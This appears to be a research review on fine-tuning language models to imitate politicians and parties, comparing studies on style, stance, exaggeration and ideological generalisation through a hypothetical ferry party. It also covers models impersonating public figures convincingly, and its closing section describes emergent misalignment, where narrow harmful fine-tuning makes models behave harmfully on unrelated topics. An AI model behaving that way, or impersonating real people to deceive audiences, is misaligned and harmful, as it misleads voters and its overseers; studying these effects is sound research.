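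Some sample speeches contain recognisable party positions. When asked for a Conservative speech, the fine-tuned Llama produced one whose speaker claimed to have long campaigned against EU membership and called for Britain to "take back control" of trade law. The phrase was the Leave campaign's slogan in 2016, so the speech contained both the slogan and the matching stance. By contrast, the stock Mistral model responded to a request for a Conservative speech in a debate about the Gulf with one that praised the EU's leadership on the environment. These are single examples from different debates, so they illustrate the difference but do not measure it.

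In a speech set in 2018, the fine-tuned Mistral used the courtesies to noble friends and select committees correctly, but its facts were less reliable. The speech marked 70 years since the atomic bombing of Japan, which happened in 1945, and dated the start of talks between Reagan and Gorbachev to the same year.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande and colleagues, had already reported this pattern outside politics. When developers trained open models to imitate stronger proprietary ones such as ChatGPT, the imitators improved in style, persona and following instructions, but fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers who compared the outputs had trouble seeing the difference. A model trained to imitate a minister is similarly likely to pick up the minister's way of speaking before the minister's knowledge of policy.

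### Reddit comments, tweets and private messages

Instead of using automatic scores, researchers often ask people whether the text sounds real. Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 Chat 7B on comments and replies from sixteen Reddit forums, including r/trump, r/europe and r/flatearth. They ran both the stock and fine-tuned models with and without a prompt that named the forum and the post. Sixteen people rated the four conditions' replies to ten comments, mixed with the original human replies.

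The fine-tuned model with the prompt scored 3.87 out of 5 for credibility, compared with 3.71 for the human replies. With so few raters and comments, that gap could easily be chance, so the result better supports the conclusion that the model's replies were about as credible as people's than that they were more credible. The stock model with the prompt was the most provocative, at 4.03.

Pazzaglia and colleagues also report that "sentiment alignment" rose from 65.4% to 78.9% with fine-tuning, and they interpret this as ideological consistency. But sentiment measures tone, and an angry reply can come from the left or the right. The training data also mixed right-wing, left-wing and conspiracy forums, so there was no single set of stances to learn. Another reason for caution is that the paper describes the training inconsistently, first as three epochs (passes through the data) on one processor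 and elsewhere as two epochs on eight processors.

Studies that directly measure style disagree about how much fine-tuning helps. *When Detection Fails* (2025) compares human tweets with tweets from GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote tweets that were too long, used too many hashtags and rarely mentioned other users. Fine-tuning brought almost every linguistic feature closer to the human level. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026), posts from fine-tuned models were also the closest to human posts, but classifiers could still tell the two apart.

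Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) found the imitations less convincing in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They compared nine open models and five methods, including fine-tuning, on replies from X, Bluesky and Reddit. Even after they had optimised the output, a classifier recognised the generated text with 70–80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning failed to make replies more realistic in some cases and made them easier to detect in others. Their results may differ from the earlier findings because their models had to imitate particular users, which is harder than writing a plausible tweet.

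Pagan and colleagues also generated 20 candidate replies at a time and selected one. When they chose the reply that was hardest to detect as machine-written, its meaning was further from what the person had written. Choosing the reply closest in meaning did not consistently make it more human-like. Similarity of meaning is broader than stance, but the result suggests that selecting a political chatbot's most natural answers may favour style at the expense of content.

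Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage over prompting when the readers know the person being imitated. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the message histories of private individuals. Their 114 participants chatted for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person, then guessed which it was. Participants mistook the best fine-tuned model for the real person in 44% of conversations and the best prompted model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a sample chat, in 25%. They correctly identified the real person in 71%. Both models could look up stored memories of the person's life.

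Removing those memories separates the effect of style from that of knowledge. Without them, the fine-tuned model still passed in 42% of conversations. On a seven-point scale of human-likeness, memories raised its average from 3.5 to 4.2 on questions about personal experience, but lowered it from 3.5 to 3.2 on general topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Shi and colleagues found that the models sometimes forced remembered details into conversations where they did not fit. A ferry chatbot with a database of party policies could likewise bring up the harbour by-laws when they are not relevant.

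The fine-tuned models also disrupted conversations more often than the prompted ones, sometimes by switching topic or opinion. Shi and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, because real messages respond to events that the text does not mention. Political speeches have the same problem. If the ferry party opposed a fare rise in March and accepted one in October after a storm damaged two boats, a model trained on both speeches may learn both positions without learning why the party changed its position.

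### What audiences notice

A model can pass as a politician without taking the politician's positions. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, had ChatGPT answer questions from thirty episodes of the BBC debate programme *Question Time* in the role of one of the guests, half of whom were politicians. ChatGPT played these roles without being fine-tuned for them, so the study shows what audiences accept but gives no evidence about fine-tuning.

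A sample of 948 people, representative of British society, rated the generated answers as more authentic than the real ones. The difference was 0.66 standard deviations when participants saw one answer at a time and 0.22 when they saw both side by side. The generated answers had larger leads in coherence and relevance, perhaps because the real guests were speaking on live television without time to prepare. Participants rated a real answer as less authentic when the researchers attached it to a random speaker, so they were not simply accepting everything.

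Participants judged about half of the generated answers to differ in content from what the guest had said, and only about a third to be similar. Similarity of content had almost no correlation with authenticity (−0.16). An answer with different content may still take the same stance, because a guest can make several arguments for the same policy. But a high authenticity rating does not show that the model's answers match the person's views.

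The audience did not notice the differences in style either. The generated answers rarely included phrases such as "I think", which the real guests used often, and repeated far more words from the question. If viewers miss differences like these, the ferry party's staff should not rely on members' impressions that the chatbot "sounds like us".

### When an imitation exaggerates

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) compared individual replies by language models with replies by the people they imitated. They selected 1,186 X users who had posted about the 2024 US presidential election, and prompted six stock models to reply to the same tweets as those users. In one condition, the prompt contained only a score for the user's political leaning. In the other, which used few-shot prompting, it contained the user's name, biography and 30 earlier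 tweets.

A classifier labelled each reply as pro-Republican (s = +1), neutral (0) or pro-Democratic (−1). Each user also had a leaning C of +1, 0 or −1, based on earlier posts. The mismatch for one reply is |C − s|/2, and the consistency score is one minus the average mismatch:

consistency = 1 − average of |C − s|/2

Nudo and colleagues calculated the same score for the users' own replies as a human baseline. For example, if a Republican user wrote five pro-Republican replies, four neutral ones and one that favoured the Democrats, the mismatches would add up to 4 × 0.5 + 1 = 3, giving a consistency of 0.7 over ten replies. An agent that praised Trump in all ten replies would score 1.0.

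The example posts pushed several agents in this direction. DeepSeek's larger model matched Republican users' leaning in about 45% of replies when given only the score, and in 95% with their posts. For neutral users, its share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The larger Gemini model was an exception, and with example posts it came closest to the users' real political output.

Agents given only the leaning score wrote few toxic replies, but with example posts the Gemini models wrote them more often than the users themselves, whose rate was about 5%. Most models also tended to write replies that were more toxic than the typical post in their prompt. Nudo and colleagues found caricature of both left- and right-leaning users, but more of right-leaning ones.

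DeepSeek also overused partisan symbols. Its replies used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as human replies did, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10–15 times as often. The example posts did not cause all of this overuse. Among replies classified as pro-Democratic, they raised the share containing emojis in five of the six models but lowered the share containing hashtags in four. DeepSeek's share with hashtags fell from 83% to 71%, still far above the human figure of under 4%.

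A caricature can get a higher consistency score than the person it imitates. The score only measures which party a reply supports, so it counts a real user's doubts, jokes and changes of subject as errors. It also misses policy reversals. An agent could support a tariff in one reply, oppose it in the next, and still score 1.0 by praising Trump in both. A better measure of faithful imitation is the gap between the agent's score and the user's own, which should ideally be zero. A campaign manager who wants message discipline might prefer the caricature, but should check its policies separately.

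Nudo and colleagues argue that training is the cause, because next-token prediction gives extra weight to slogans and labels that help predict the surrounding text. Their experiment cannot test this, since they did not train any models. The loss formula also gives every token the same weight. Their prompts are another possible cause, because giving an agent a profile and telling it to reply accordingly could lead it to display that profile.

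The way a program selects tokens can also exaggerate a habit. Suppose a model has correctly learned that the ferry party ends 80% of its speeches with "Our water, our boats". If the ending is a single choice between using the slogan and leaving it out, a temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them, raising the slogan's probability to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. At a temperature of zero, the slogan ends every answer. The staff should therefore compare the chatbot's slogan rate with the party's own before they attribute the repetition to the training data.

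There is some evidence that fine-tuning exaggerates less than prompting. Fine-tuning reduced the excess hashtags in *When Detection Fails*, and the most provocative replies in the Reddit experiment came from a model that had only a prompt. Korver and colleagues also found lower toxicity in fine-tuned models. But Pazzaglia and colleagues mention that their fine-tuned model wrote increasingly extreme replies in polarised discussions, though they do not quantify this.

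### Stance in partisan tweets

In *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies* (2023), He, Guo and colleagues tested whether a model trained on a community's posts learns its stances along with its tone. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 Chat 7B on a dataset with 4.7 million tweets from each side of US politics. Each training example paired a request for a liberal or conservative perspective, often on a named person or topic, with a real tweet as the answer. The model is now several generations old, but few studies have separated stance from tone so directly.

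The researchers generated 1,000 responses on each issue and classified their stance, emotions and moral language. They compared the distribution of these classifications with that of real tweets from the same political side, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model was closer to the real tweets than the stock model given the same requests. Each issue counts twice, once for liberals and once for conservatives.

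| | COVID-19 tweets | Abortion tweets | Tweets by members of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 12 |
| Emotions | – | 10 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Moral language | 10 of 10 | – | 12 of 12 |

Fine-tuning taught the models tone far more reliably than stance. One pair of emotion results for Congress exactly matches a row of the stance results, probably because of a copying error, but correcting it would hardly change the overall finding.

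The model may have taken the right side and still produced poor stance results. Suppose 70% of real liberal tweets on an issue are against a proposal, 20% are neutral and 10% are in favour. A model that opposes the proposal every time has a divergence of ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36, which is worse than many of the stock model's results. It reproduces the community's majority stance but none of the minority stances, much like the exaggerating agents on X.

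He and colleagues ran a second test that is less sensitive to exaggeration. For each stance (for, against and neutral), they checked whether the model and the real tweets associated it more with the same side, liberal or conservative. On abortion, the stock and fine-tuned models were each correct in 13 of 15 cases. On the Congress topics, the stock model was correct in 15 of 18 and the fine-tuned one in 13. The published COVID-19 accuracies cannot be right, because an accuracy over three stances must be a multiple of one third and these are not. On the other topics, the stock model already assigned most stances to the correct side when asked for a liberal or conservative view, and fine-tuning on partisan tweets did not improve on that.

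The COVID-19 results are the best evidence that community text can also teach stance. Fine-tuning moved the model closer to real tweets on masks and school closures for both sides, and on lockdowns for conservatives. The model also moved closer on vaccines, although its training tweets ended in April 2020, eight months before the first Americans were vaccinated outside trials, so it could not have copied that stance from tweets about the vaccination campaign. It may have drawn on older arguments about vaccines, or connected the partisan labels with text about the pandemic in LLaMA-2's pretraining data.

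## Whether training on talking points produces positions on new questions

Voters will ask the ferry party's chatbot about matters that the party's speeches never mention. The vaccine results from He and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may influence such answers. Other researchers have tested this more directly by training models on short statements of position, then giving them questionnaires, bills or entire topics left out of the training data. The models usually moved towards the intended side of politics, but there is much less evidence that they learned the programme of a particular party or faction.

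A new question may be about a topic the party's speeches already cover or one they never mention. If the speeches discuss ferries, a model can answer "Should the council lease the ferries?" by staying close to them. If the party has never discussed school meals, the model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining about similar parties. In Converse's terms, it has to guess the rest of a package of beliefs from one part of it.

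### Turning politicians' statements into training data

In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried to teach models finer distinctions than left and right. They divided US politics into five positions: progressive left, left wing, centre, right wing and conservative right. Neighbouring positions differ mostly in willingness to compromise. In the paper's examples, the progressive left would ban fossil fuels immediately, while the left wing would move to renewable energy in stages.

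The researchers collected 250,760 statements by 447 politicians from OnTheIssues.org, a website that compiles politicians' views from speeches, press releases and other sources. They assigned each politician to one of the five groups based on the bills they had co-sponsored in Congress. GPT-4o then rewrote the statements as first-person opinions and wrote a neutral question for each. For example, "Abolish the death penalty" became "I believe the death penalty should be abolished", in answer to "What is your stance on the death penalty?".

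Such answers are very similar to talking points. They also devote a larger share of their tokens to the stance than speeches do. The models trained on four tasks:

- answering these questions, with between 2,093 examples for the centre and 6,843 for the progressive left
- filling gaps in sentences from the Democratic and Republican manifestos, or in centrist sentences that GPT-4o had written
- ranking five statements on one topic, from the one they agreed with most to the one they agreed with least
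- listing the subjects that a bill in Congress deals with

The manifesto task emphasizes stance. In one example, the missing words include "support" in a sentence about amending a law on national monuments. The model can copy the rest of the sentence from the prompt, so most of the loss comes from the missing words. The bill task teaches no stance, because the correct list of subjects is the same for a progressive and a conservative.

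Paschalides and colleagues first trained left, centre and right versions of each base model on the questions, manifestos and bills. They then used the questions and rankings to train the left version further into progressive-left and left-wing models, and split the right version in the same way. Doing this with Phi-2 (2.7 billion weights), Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave fifteen fine-tuned models.

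For comparison, they prompted the original models to role-play a named ideology. They tested the fine-tuned models both with and without such a prompt. They conclude that fine-tuning significantly improves a model's ability to represent the five positions, and that naming the ideology adds little.

Every training example included a system message, an instruction placed before the user's request, that described the model as "an entity with a strong and unwavering political ideology" and forbade any departure from that ideology. A test prompt printed in the appendix contains the same message. The condition "without explicit prompts" therefore omits the name of the ideology but still includes an instruction to have one. The results show which side a fine-tuned model takes when instructed to take one, but not whether it would take a side in an ordinary conversation.

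The models could hedge even when instructed to prefer ideological purity to compromise. In one answer in the appendix, the conservative-right version of Phi-2 rates greater acceptance of transgender people as "somewhat bad for society", but it also calls for respect for everyone and describes the issue as complex, as a cautious assistant would.

### Ranking political statements

In the first test, each model ranked sets of five statements, one from each position. The researchers had used 80% of the sets for training and kept the rest for testing. They compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which for five items is

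ρ = 1 − Σd²/20

where d is the difference between a statement's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. If the first and third statements trade places, Σd² is 8 and ρ is 0.6.

For the conservative right, Phi-2's score rose from 0.32 with role-play prompting to 0.63 with fine-tuning, which is roughly what one such trade would produce. This was Phi-2's largest gain, and the other results are more mixed. Each cell below shows the original model's score when the prompt names the ideology, then the fine-tuned model's score when it doesn't. The scores presumably compare each model's ranking with the dataset's ranking for that position, since comparing a model's ranking with itself would always show perfect agreement.

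| Position | Phi-2 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive left | 0.30 → 0.33 | 0.32 → 0.57 | 0.72 → 0.41 |
| Left wing | 0.28 → 0.35 | 0.32 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.61 |
| Centre | 0.14 → 0.27 | 0.19 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.28 |
| Right wing | 0.27 → 0.37 | 0.27 → 0.34 | 0.40 → 0.43 |
| Conservative right | 0.32 → 0.63 | 0.32 → 0.59 | 0.42 → 0.78 |
| Average | 0.26 → 0.39 | 0.28 → 0.47 | 0.57 → 0.50 |

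Phi-2 and Mistral improved on all five positions with fine-tuning, but Llama 3 got worse on three. Llama 3 with a prompt and no fine-tuning had the highest average in the table. These results contradict the paper's statement that the fine-tuned models consistently outperformed the original ones. Naming the ideology was also sometimes more than a minor refinement, raising the fine-tuned Mistral's average from 0.47 to 0.58.

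The gains are weak evidence that training produces positions on new questions. The test used the same format as the training, and its statements came from the same collection as the question-and-answer examples, so a model could have already seen a test statement as the correct answer to a question. Some models also confused neighbouring positions. The fine-tuned centrist Phi-2 scored 0.27 for agreement with its own position and 0.50 for agreement with a neighbouring one.

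### Left, centre and right in the questionnaires

Online political questionnaires are a better test, because their questions were not part of the training data. Paschalides and colleagues used the Political Compass Test and three others. With role-play prompting, the progressive-left models scored 2.44 points further left on average than the centrist ones on the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10. After fine-tuning, the gap was 7.38 points. On the Political Coordinates Test, which runs from −100 to 100, the gap between the progressive left and the conservative right grew from 4.2 points to 28.5.

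Kamal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on neutral text can also change a model's answers. But training alone cannot explain why left-wing and right-wing data moved these models in opposite directions. The questionnaire results therefore support the claim that the models learned a general direction and applied it to questions that were not in their training data. However, the training data often covered the same topics as the questions, since the politicians' statements addressed 65 of them.

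Distinctions between neighbouring positions were much less clear. On the Political Compass economic scale, the conservative-right models scored 0.44 points to the left of the right-wing ones before fine-tuning, which is the wrong order. Fine-tuning put them 1.88 points to the right, but the p-value was 0.17, so a gap this large would appear about 17% of the time if the two positions did not differ. The progressive-left models moved from 0.74 to 1.03 points left of the left-wing ones, with a p-value of 0.52. The appendix gives 0.97 for the same pair, which is not significant either.

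A larger experiment might find a difference between these neighbouring models. The Political Compass Test is sensitive to wording, so gaps of one or two points are especially hard to interpret. By contrast, the fine-tuned centrist models differed significantly from both the left-wing and the right-wing ones. The models seem to have learned the three positions that the first stage of training was meant to teach. The paper gives no scores for the first-stage models, so readers cannot tell whether the second stage added anything.

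This difference matters to the ferry party because it shares an island with another left-wing party. Its chatbot needs to reflect where the two disagree, and a general shift to the left would not achieve that.

### Co-sponsoring bills in Congress

The third test asked the models whether they would co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills in the US Congress. Each prompt gave the bill's title, text, policy area and subjects, and the party of the politician who introduced it.

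The researchers scored the answers using a method that GovTrack, a website that follows Congress, applies to real members. The method starts with a table of how often each member has co-sponsored bills introduced by each other member. Singular value decomposition then finds the main patterns in the table, and the second pattern usually separates left from right. Members who co-sponsor bills by the same colleagues get similar scores, from 0 (left) to 1 (right).

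To compare a model with the real members in its position, Paschalides and colleagues calculated

z = (model's score − members' average) / members' standard deviation

A z-score of 0 means the model matches the average member, and the researchers count scores between −1 and 1 as similar. Each cell again shows role-play prompting first and fine-tuning second.

| Position | Phi-2 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
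|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive left | −0.24 → 1.32 | −0.71 → 1.12 | −0.92 → 1.74 |
| Left wing | −1.51 → 1.25 | −2.67 → 0.66 | −2.33 → −0.81 |
| Centre | 0.32 → 0.43 | −0.47 → 1.29 | −1.71 → 0.33 |
| Right wing | 1.40 → 2.34 | 1.72 → 0.96 | 2.44 → −1.17 |
| Conservative right | 0.91 → 1.18 | 1.18 → −0.55 | 0.96 → −0.48 |

Fine-tuning brought eight of the fifteen models closer to real politicians and moved seven farther away, including all three progressive-left models. Phi-2, whose ranking score for the conservative right had nearly doubled, got worse on four of five positions. The score of Llama 3's progressive-left model rose from 0.111 to 0.263, which made it practically interchangeable on this test with the left-wing model, which scored 0.277.

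The average distance from zero fell from 1.30 to 1.04, mostly because fine-tuning corrected some large errors for the left wing and right wing. But by the researchers' criterion, seven of the fifteen models resembled real members with role-play prompting alone, seven with fine-tuning alone, and nine with both. The published table marks 13 of the fine-tuned models as similar, but several of these have scores outside the stated range, such as 1.32.

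The paper's text contradicts its table in other places. The text says that fine-tuning consistently did better than prompting. Its first example is the centrist Phi-2, whose z-score supposedly improved from 0.275 to 0.375, although the second number is farther from zero. The table gives different scores, 0.320 and 0.430. The text also says that the fine-tuned Llama 3 exaggerated the extremity of the progressive left and the right wing, but in the table both models were more moderate than the politicians they imitated.

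The count of eight closer and seven farther may overstate how many models moved closer to the real members. The left-wing z-scores imply that real left-wing members averaged about 0.31, but the appendix gives 0.246. If the appendix is right, all three left-wing models also moved away from the real members, and the count becomes five closer and ten farther.

A model could also do well on this test without considering any policies. The score depends on whose bills the model supports, and the prompt states the sponsor's party. A model that backed every Democratic bill and rejected every Republican one would look like a left-leaning politician. The researchers suggest that naming the ideology sometimes helped because the models connected it with the sponsor's party. The ferry party's staff could avoid this problem by giving their chatbot real council motions with the proposers' names and parties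 removed, then comparing its votes with those of the party's councillors.

### Training on one topic and testing on others

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, tested ideological generalisation, meaning a shift in a model's politics on topics absent from its fine-tuning data. They assembled about 6,000 questions and requests on six topics: guns and crime, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each, without naming the leaning.

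The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from one topic and one side, after removing any question that also concerned another of the six topics. A question about the cost of immigration to taxpayers, for instance, would have taught the model something about the economy.

GPT-4 labelled the fine-tuned models' answers as left, right or neutral. The score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. The table shows the scores before and after training on right-leaning answers about immigration alone.

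| Topic tested | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration (trained) | −0.02 → 0.88 | −0.29 → 0.87 |
| Guns and crime | −0.06 → −0.25 | −0.11 → 0.64 |
| Economy and inequality | −0.66 → −0.18 | −0.78 → 0.62 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.78 → −0.08 | −0.85 → 0.40 |
| Race | −0.83 → −0.19 | −0.82 → 0.53 |
| Science | 0.00 → −0.06 | −0.52 → 0.16 |

GPT-3.5 went from leaning left to leaning right on all five untrained topics. Llama 2 moved a long way to the right on three of them but still leaned slightly left. On guns, it moved left. However, after training on right-leaning answers about the economy, Llama 2 leaned right on all five other topics, with scores from 0.08 on gender to 0.48 on guns. Training it on left-leaning answers about any one topic moved it left on all the others.

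One of the strongest results came from GPT-3.5 after training on right-leaning answers about gender and sexuality. GPT-4 labelled 87% of the fine-tuned model's answers about guns as right-leaning, although the training data was supposed to contain nothing about guns. GPT-4, a stronger model, did about as well when told to write right-leaning answers about guns. It labelled 88% of those answers as right-leaning.

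A small amount of data changed Llama 2's politics. After fine-tuning on only 100 left-leaning answers about gender, its scores on race and the economy were close to −1. The same number of right-leaning answers moved its scores on those two topics well to the right but hardly affected its score on immigration. Chen and colleagues also mixed 1,000 partisan answers with 52,000 from a general instruction dataset, and the model's politics still shifted substantially.

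The models might only have learned phrases that GPT-4 recognises as partisan. To check, the researchers gave them the Political Compass Test and scored it using the test's own formula, which counts agreement and disagreement and ignores style. Training on any of the six topics moved both models in the expected direction, which makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to wording.

A different judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, also labeled the answers to those questions, again on the scale from −1 to 1. GPT-3.5's answers shifted to the right by 0.63 to 0.89, depending on the training topic. Llama 2's shifted by 0.03 to 0.34, so in the weakest case almost nothing carried over from the training topic.

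The template for generating answers requested one that "reflects a distinct political ideology", so the models were told to take a side, as in the five-position experiment. The original models answered under similar instructions, so comparing them with the fine-tuned models is still fair. But a fine-tuned chatbot might be less partisan with voters who only want practical information, such as a ferry timetable.

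A bigger limitation for parties is that a left-right score does not show whether a model agrees with any particular party. The US has two dominant parties, so the typical right-leaning answer is often close to the Republican one. The ferry party has no such national counterpart, so a model that extended the party's policy to the buses would count as generalising successfully even though it contradicted the party.

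The staff could test for this by leaving every speech about one topic, such as the harbour, out of the training data and then comparing the model's answers on that topic with the party's actual record. They could also question a second copy, trained without any of the party's speeches but told about the party's ferry policy in the prompt. Its answers would show how many of the party's other positions the model could have guessed without training on the speeches.

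### What different training texts add to a slogan

The talking point "Our water, our boats" shows which side the party is on, but not its reasons, the alternatives it would reject, or its policy on leases. Developers of political models have tried several ways to supply this information.

Rozado fine-tuned two early political models on essays and books. He made LeftWingGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 34,434 passages (about 7.6 million tokens) from magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker* and writers including Joseph Stiglitz. He trained RightWingGPT on a similar amount of text from sources such as *National Review* and Thomas Sowell. The two models moved to opposite sides on political questionnaires.

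A model could apply the arguments in essays to new cases. But Rozado also trained each model on partisan answers written by GPT-3.5, so the essays may not have caused the change. His training texts also ranged so widely that few questionnaire topics can have been entirely new. Chen and colleagues later produced large shifts in the same family of models with about 1,000 short answers, which suggests that ready-made answers can produce much of the change.

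According to Paschalides and colleagues, *Llama meets EU* (Chalkidis and Brandl, 2024) used debates from the European Parliament to represent the views of individual parties. Unlike left- and right-leaning magazines, these debates connect a party with a stance on a specific proposal. Because there are several parties on each side, a tester can also check whether a model has learned a party's positions or only whether the party is on the left or right. But the speeches also contain a great deal of parliamentary style, which ParliaBench's models learned readily.

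Preference training adds examples of answers that a party would reject, which can teach a model where the party's position ends. For the ferry party, it would be useful to include a long private lease among the rejected answers, as well as an outright sale, because a model might otherwise accept the lease as a compromise. PoliTune (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) built its training data from posts on Truth Social, a right-leaning platform, and from left-leaning Reddit forums. Korver and colleagues later used its data and DPO method to train the models in their audit.

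*Digital Pantheon* (2026) combines several of these methods to simulate coalition talks in Flanders after the 2019 election. It uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce chosen answers, and then DPO to strengthen each party's commitments. During the talks, a retrieval system finds relevant passages in the party's manifesto and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval gives the agent details that its weights may not have stored and makes its claims easier to trace to a published policy.

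The project attributes each clause of the simulated agreement to a party and a passage in its manifesto, then compares the result with the agreement that N-VA, CD&V and Open Vld adopted in 2019. It lists partisan consistency during extended negotiations among its contributions. However, a successful simulation would not by itself show that fine-tuning had taught the agents their positions, because they could retrieve passages from the manifesto throughout. To separate the effects of fine-tuning and retrieval, researchers would have to run the same negotiations with fine-tuning alone and with retrieval alone.

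The real coalition agreement is also an imperfect standard for a party's positions, because parties give up parts of their manifestos to join a government. An agent that followed its manifesto faithfully and conceded nothing would never reproduce that agreement.

### Whether fine-tuning works better than a prompt

In their audit, Korver and colleagues used a one-sentence instruction to make seven models play left-wing and right-wing people. They also fine-tuned two of the models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, for nine set-ups in total. They measured political leanings with the Political Compass Test and with questions asking for opinions on subjects such as the Republican Party. Three judge models scored the answers to those questions.

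The audit's evidence that fine-tuning matches the target ideology better than role-play prompting is stronger for right-wing personas. The original models leaned slightly left, and the role-playing versions kept some of that lean, while fine-tuning largely removed it. Role-playing models tended to be further left than fine-tuned ones whichever side they were imitating, which could make them a closer match for left-wing personas.

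To test reasoning, the audit used multiple-choice questions on formal logic and logical fallacies from MMLU, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark.

| Model | Original | Left-wing fine-tuning | Right-wing fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.1% | 51.2% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.6% | 45.0% | 26.6% |

The questions have four options, so the right-wing Mistral did barely better than guessing. Llama 3's score barely fell after right-wing training but dropped about ten percentage points after left-wing training, so the losses were not tied to one side's politics. The audit gives these scores only for the original and fine-tuned models, so they do not measure how much reasoning ability the role-playing models lost.

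Worse reasoning could affect positions on new questions. To decide whether a 30-year lease conflicts with public ownership, the ferry model has to work out what the lease would do. A model that has lost this ability may instead answer based on which side the proposal sounds like it came from.

To measure hallucination, Korver and colleagues used 259 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit common misconceptions, and checked whether each answer was closer to a listed true answer or a listed false one. Accuracy generally fell further with fine-tuning than with role-play prompting, especially for right-wing models. But on politically sensitive questions, the left-wing fine-tuned models did better than the role-playing ones. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning reduced accuracy because the training data drew on social media posts that nobody had fact-checked. A party's model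 trained on carefully checked policy papers might lose less accuracy, though the audit did not test this.

All the fine-tuned models in these tests are small or several generations old. The larger models in the audit, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 2, role-played without fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues compared four models of different sizes and found that the largest, GPT-3.5, ended up with the strongest partisan lean and the smallest, GPT-2 XL, with the weakest. However, they had to assume GPT-3.5's size, and the models differed in other ways too. If the pattern holds for larger models, a party could shift a current model's politics with even less data. But the comparison measured how far the models moved to the left or right, and a large model could move a long way without getting better at distinguishing the ferry party's positions from those of its neighbours.

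## How narrow training data can change a model's wider politics

Chen and colleagues used openly political training answers. Researchers have since reported wide shifts in models' politics after fine-tuning on dry answers about tax, opinions about country music and an old essay on evolution reworded to sound like Donald Trump. In another experiment, training on the names of sports teams changed a model's political answers, but in no partisan direction. The main proposed explanation for the partisan shifts is that fine-tuning changes the kind of speaker the model imitates, and the model adopts that speaker's other opinions too.

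### Inferring a speaker from the text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this idea for AI assistants in general in *The Persona Selection Model*. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of people. To predict the next line of a Barack Obama speech, for example, it needs some representation of what Obama tends to say. Later training settles on one character, the assistant. For a training example with question x and answer y, Marks et al. ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They predict that training on the example makes the assistant more like that character on unrelated questions too. They consider this a useful way to think about assistants but are unsure how complete it is.

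The idea resembles Bayes' rule. For two possible speakers, A and B,

odds of A after training = odds of A before × P(text | A) / P(text | B)

Suppose that a conservative economist is only 1.1 times as likely as a neutral one to write each of 200 answers. If the answers were independent evidence, they would multiply the odds that the writer is the conservative rather than the neutral economist by 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. The example shows how a slant too mild to notice in any single answer could add up to a clear sign of who is speaking, although fine-tuning does not carry out this calculation and one writer's answers are not independent.

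Marks and colleagues cite a non-political example of the same pattern. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. A nineteenth-century speaker would have used the old names and given the old number, though the names themselves imply nothing about the number of states.

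One rival explanation is that further training on almost anything might weaken the habits of declining, hedging and pushing back that developers train into stock assistants. The model would then agree more readily with whatever a question suggests. The other is that fine-tuning adds noise, making answers less repeatable without shifting them in a particular direction.

Noise in a model's answers can look like a political shift. Suppose a model always rates its support for a policy at 9 on a scale from 0 to 9, and after fine-tuning, one answer in five is a random number from that scale. Its average falls to 8.1, because a score of 9 can only move down. If the policy is liberal, the model will seem to have become more conservative.

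The three explanations make different predictions:

| | After left- and right-leaning training | After balanced training | When the same question is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inferred speaker** | Opposite shifts across many topics | Little shift | Answers stay fairly stable |
| **Loss of restraint** | More extreme answers to leading questions from either side | Much the same | Answers may stay stable |
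| **Added noise** | Similar scattered changes in both models | Much the same | Answers vary more |

More than one of these effects can occur in the same model. Much of the evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure computer code, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Su and colleagues in which data written in character produced stronger and more transferable misalignment than data that was only incorrect. This favours the speaker explanation, because errors alone give fewer clues about who is making them.

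Losing trained refusals cannot fully explain emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never been safety-trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers made this version about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary one.

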